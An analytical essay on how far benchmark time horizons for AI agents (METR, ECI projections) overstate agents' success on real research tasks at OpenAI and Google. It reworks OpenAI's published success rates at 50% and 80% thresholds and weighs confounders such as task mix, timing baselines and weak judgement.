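Naam puts the time horizon for 80% success on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He bases his projections on the ECI. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. His chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, so a model five points higher should reach about 8 hours. He calculates that the projected horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies projections of 8.8 and 6.2 hours. He also estimates that the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too long.

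A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the projected horizon doubles every 4.3 months. If real work improves at the same rate, it will trail the projection by a little under two years, and a forecaster could correct the error by making every date that much later. If real work improves more slowly, the delay will keep growing. Naam's second claim therefore matters more to a forecast than the first.

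It is also supported by less data. The chart Google published with Gemini 4 Argon covers only one period, so all the evidence about growth comes from OpenAI.

People noticed a large gap well before 2026, so a large gap now is not a sign of a recent slowdown. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI had automated so little real work if it could do most hour-long tasks, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. No one had fitted a trend to real research tasks before OpenAI released its figures. METR fitted its line to its own tasks, and Naam's comparison tests whether that line holds for different work.

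### What OpenAI counted

The first detailed figures came on 6 September, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

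Many of the successes in that post needed human help. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports how often agents succeed on their own. Naam notes that OpenAI also updated its method, so a forecaster shouldn't combine the two sets of figures into one trend.

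According to the November post, agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

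### The same data at two success rates

The logistic curve that METR uses to find time horizons also gives a rough horizon for OpenAI's agents. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. The calculation represents the two bands of task length by their geometric midpoints, 2.83 hours and 5.66 hours.

In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, a fall of 0.46 for one doubling in length. The curve reaches a 50% success rate, where the log-odds are zero, at 2.2 hours, which is 0.35 doublings below 2.83 hours. It reaches 80%, where the log-odds are 1.39, at 16 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings below 2.83 hours.

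| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Over those seven months, the ECI trend and Naam's conversion rule predict 1.6 doublings of the 80% horizon. The observed gain was 0.4, so the shortfall is 1.3 doublings after rounding. At 50% success, the observed gain was 1.4 doublings. If the same rule applies, the shortfall is only 0.2, or about a month of progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's version of the index rose faster, by 16.4 points a year. Using that rate raises the expected gain to 1.9 doublings and adds 0.3 to both shortfalls.

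Whether progress looks fast or stalled therefore depends largely on the success rate chosen. The agents would take about two years to achieve another five doublings at the growth rate measured for 50% success, but nearly eight years at the rate measured for 80% success.

Marcus calls 50% a low bar, and he is right about unsupervised work. When a person checks the result, the success rate an agent needs to be useful depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. Delegating the task saves an average of 83 minutes before checking time is counted. The saving falls to about an hour if checking takes 20 minutes, and delegating loses time if checking takes 90 minutes. According to TechRadar, work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

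### How much to trust the 80% figure

These horizons are rough estimates from two data points per month, and the 80% values are extrapolated to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. A small change in one success rate can change the 80% horizon a lot. If October's rate in the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and at 38% it would be 7 minutes. A better result on long tasks shortens the 80% horizon because it makes the fitted curve shallower. The 50% horizon, which is close to the data, only varies between 2.0 and 2.3 hours.

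An error of 3 points is quite possible, because that is one standard error for a band with about 250 sessions, and the classifier's mistakes add further error. The March and October curves also cross at about eight minutes, which would mean that October's agents did worse than March's on the shortest tasks. Either researchers had changed what they asked for or the extrapolation fails at that length.

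The result is very different if both months' curves must have the same slope. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.58 per doubling of task length, the curves match all four published rates to within 1.5 percentage points. The 80% horizon then rises from 7 minutes to 28 and doubles every three and a half months, faster than the projection. The four rates aren't enough to determine which version is right.

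OpenAI's data on shorter tasks can distinguish between the two versions, because they make different predictions for the band from 15 to 30 minutes, whose geometric midpoint is about 21 minutes.

| Predicted success at 21 minutes | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 70% | 77% |
| Shared slope | 61% | 84% |

With about 150 graded tasks from October, the two predictions for that month would be two standard errors apart. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data supports separate slopes. He estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes even after adjusting it upwards, whereas a shared slope gives 28 minutes before any adjustment. He also found slow growth at 80% success between June and October. A real stall in reliability is therefore the more likely explanation for now, though this conclusion relies on the same company's data.

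METR's own tasks have produced such a stall before. tdo gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, up from an earlier best of 20. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the later Claude model at 27 minutes, even though its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's. At the end of 2025, the 80% series therefore showed almost no progress since the summer. Within months, Mythos had reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours. METR had revised its tasks by then, but a revision is unlikely to account for a ninefold rise. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* observed that the two horizons had moved together over the longer record, so one can lag for a while and then catch up.

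### Impossible requests

Some failures are not the agent's fault, because a researcher may give ambiguous instructions or request something impossible, or the agent's tools may break. Naam allowed for all these possibilities when he raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes, and he reports that the uncertainty barely affects his conclusions.

Impossible tasks would put a ceiling on the benchmark's success rates. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% at any task length. If a tenth were impossible, dividing each success rate by 0.9 would give the rate on the remaining tasks. Refitting the separate curves to OpenAI's published rates after this correction gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October. The 50% horizon rises from one hour to three.

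Naam is right that an allowance of this size can't close a 33-fold gap. The allowance matters more for his claim about growth. The 80% horizon grew by 30% in seven months without the allowance and by 70% with it. Growth of 70% is still well short of the threefold growth the projection requires, but it shortens the doubling time from 19 months to about nine.

### Whose time sets the length of a task

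METR and OpenAI may be using different baselines for how long a task takes. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR timed experts in the field who had never worked with the code in question. An OpenAI researcher who wrote that code could finish much sooner. Naam cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold.

With the full factor of ten, METR's 8.8 hours would correspond to 53 minutes for someone who knows the code. The gap would shrink from 33 times to 3.3 at OpenAI and from 41 times to 4.1 at Google. However, ten is the upper end, and the correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the bands are based on estimated human effort.

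A constant difference in speed, like METR's own timing errors, shifts every horizon without changing how fast it grows, so it can't explain why the gap is growing.

Errors in the estimated times would distort the curve in another way. If the estimates put many two-hour tasks in the longer band and many eight-hour tasks in the shorter one, success would seem to depend less on task length than it does, making the curve too shallow and the 80% horizon too short. OpenAI could check this by timing its own staff on a sample of tasks.

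### Changes in what researchers delegate

As agents improve, people give them harder work. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. The time bands correct for length, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

A change in the mix of delegated tasks can lower the average success rate even if the agents do as well as before on each kind of task. The agents' success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for running models. If delegated tasks were split evenly between the two, the average would be 52%. If the share of coding rose to 70%, the average would fall to 41%.

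The change could equally have made progress look faster. The same September post shows notable growth in monitoring and technical help. Agents do well at both, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November post, gives a 72% success rate for technical questions. Researchers may also have learned which requests work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) relays OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in what people delegate. Without more data, a forecaster can't tell whether to add an allowance for harder tasks or subtract one for easier ones.

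The agents' total working time also rose. Infobae reports that each researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Much of the increase came from running several agents at once, but if agents also spent longer on each task, some of the higher success rate came from the extra time and not from better models.

### Messy work and weak judgement

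Real work also differs in kind from a benchmark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them limit resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of METR's original tasks. He thinks METR should have made that its main result.

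The models in that comparison are now old, and the rate of improvement matters more here than the level of performance. According to emptysqua.re's review, METR found that AI improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that still holds, messiness explains part of the gap between benchmarks and real work but does not widen it.

Slower growth more likely comes from weak judgement, which is hard to train with reinforcement learning because software can't check whether a model chose a good research direction. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

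Those results show that models were weak at judgement in late 2026, but not how fast the models were improving. A count of zero useful designs is an especially poor measure of progress, because a model could improve considerably before producing its first useful one.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, found the same weakness in a whole research project. The researchers took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. When they reviewed their own work and found problems, they mostly added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent, so a tight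 spending limit doesn't explain the failures. However, the study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers.

Infobae reports similar complaints from some OpenAI researchers, who think agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These views are compatible, since an agent can still be very useful to researchers who make up for its poor judgement.

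Other figures from OpenAI fit this explanation less well. TechRadar reports that between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If weak judgement caused most failures, infrastructure should have been among the easier categories, because checking whether a program runs takes little judgement. But the classifier may pass flawed written summaries more often than broken code, and infrastructure tasks may take longer. High-level planning was also only a tiny part of the agents' output, so the average success rate is weak evidence of how well they would choose a research programme.

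### Data that would decide between the explanations

| Explanation | What it would mean | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible requests and broken tools | Masking | People attempt a random sample of the tasks agents failed |
| Harder tasks delegated over time | Masking of growth | March's agents and October's agents do the same tasks |
| People timed on different clocks | The benchmark uses a different unit of length | Insiders and outsiders do the same tasks |
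| Messy tasks | The benchmark measures something else | Agents do messy and tidy tasks of equal length |
| Weak judgement | The benchmark measures something else, which may improve more slowly | METR repeats its judgement tasks with each new model |

Differences in timing and messiness could plausibly account for most of a 33-fold gap, so the gap by itself gives little reason to think AI progress has slowed. Naam's claim about growth is harder to dismiss. If it is right, the trend on METR's tasks can continue while forecasts of automated research based on it overestimate actual progress by a growing margin.

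In the most useful experiment, OpenAI would draw a random sample from the tasks its researchers delegated in October, restore the files as they were, and run March's and October's agents on every task with the same token budget. Graders who didn't know which agent had done the work would score the results. Because the tasks and budget would be the same, any difference would come from the agents. The sample should include plenty of tasks shorter than an hour, where the 80% horizon lies. Repeating the experiment with tasks from March would show whether researchers had moved on to harder work.

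Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can measure progress on a public research project. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to do this. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

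METR then looks for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people produce the same improvement. Its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents get credit for small improvements instead of a pass or a fail, so METR doesn't have to choose between a 50% and an 80% success threshold. The measure still depends on an estimate of human effort, and one speedrun can't represent all AI research. Repeating it on several projects as new models come out could show whether agents are getting better at real research at roughly the rate their benchmark scores imply.
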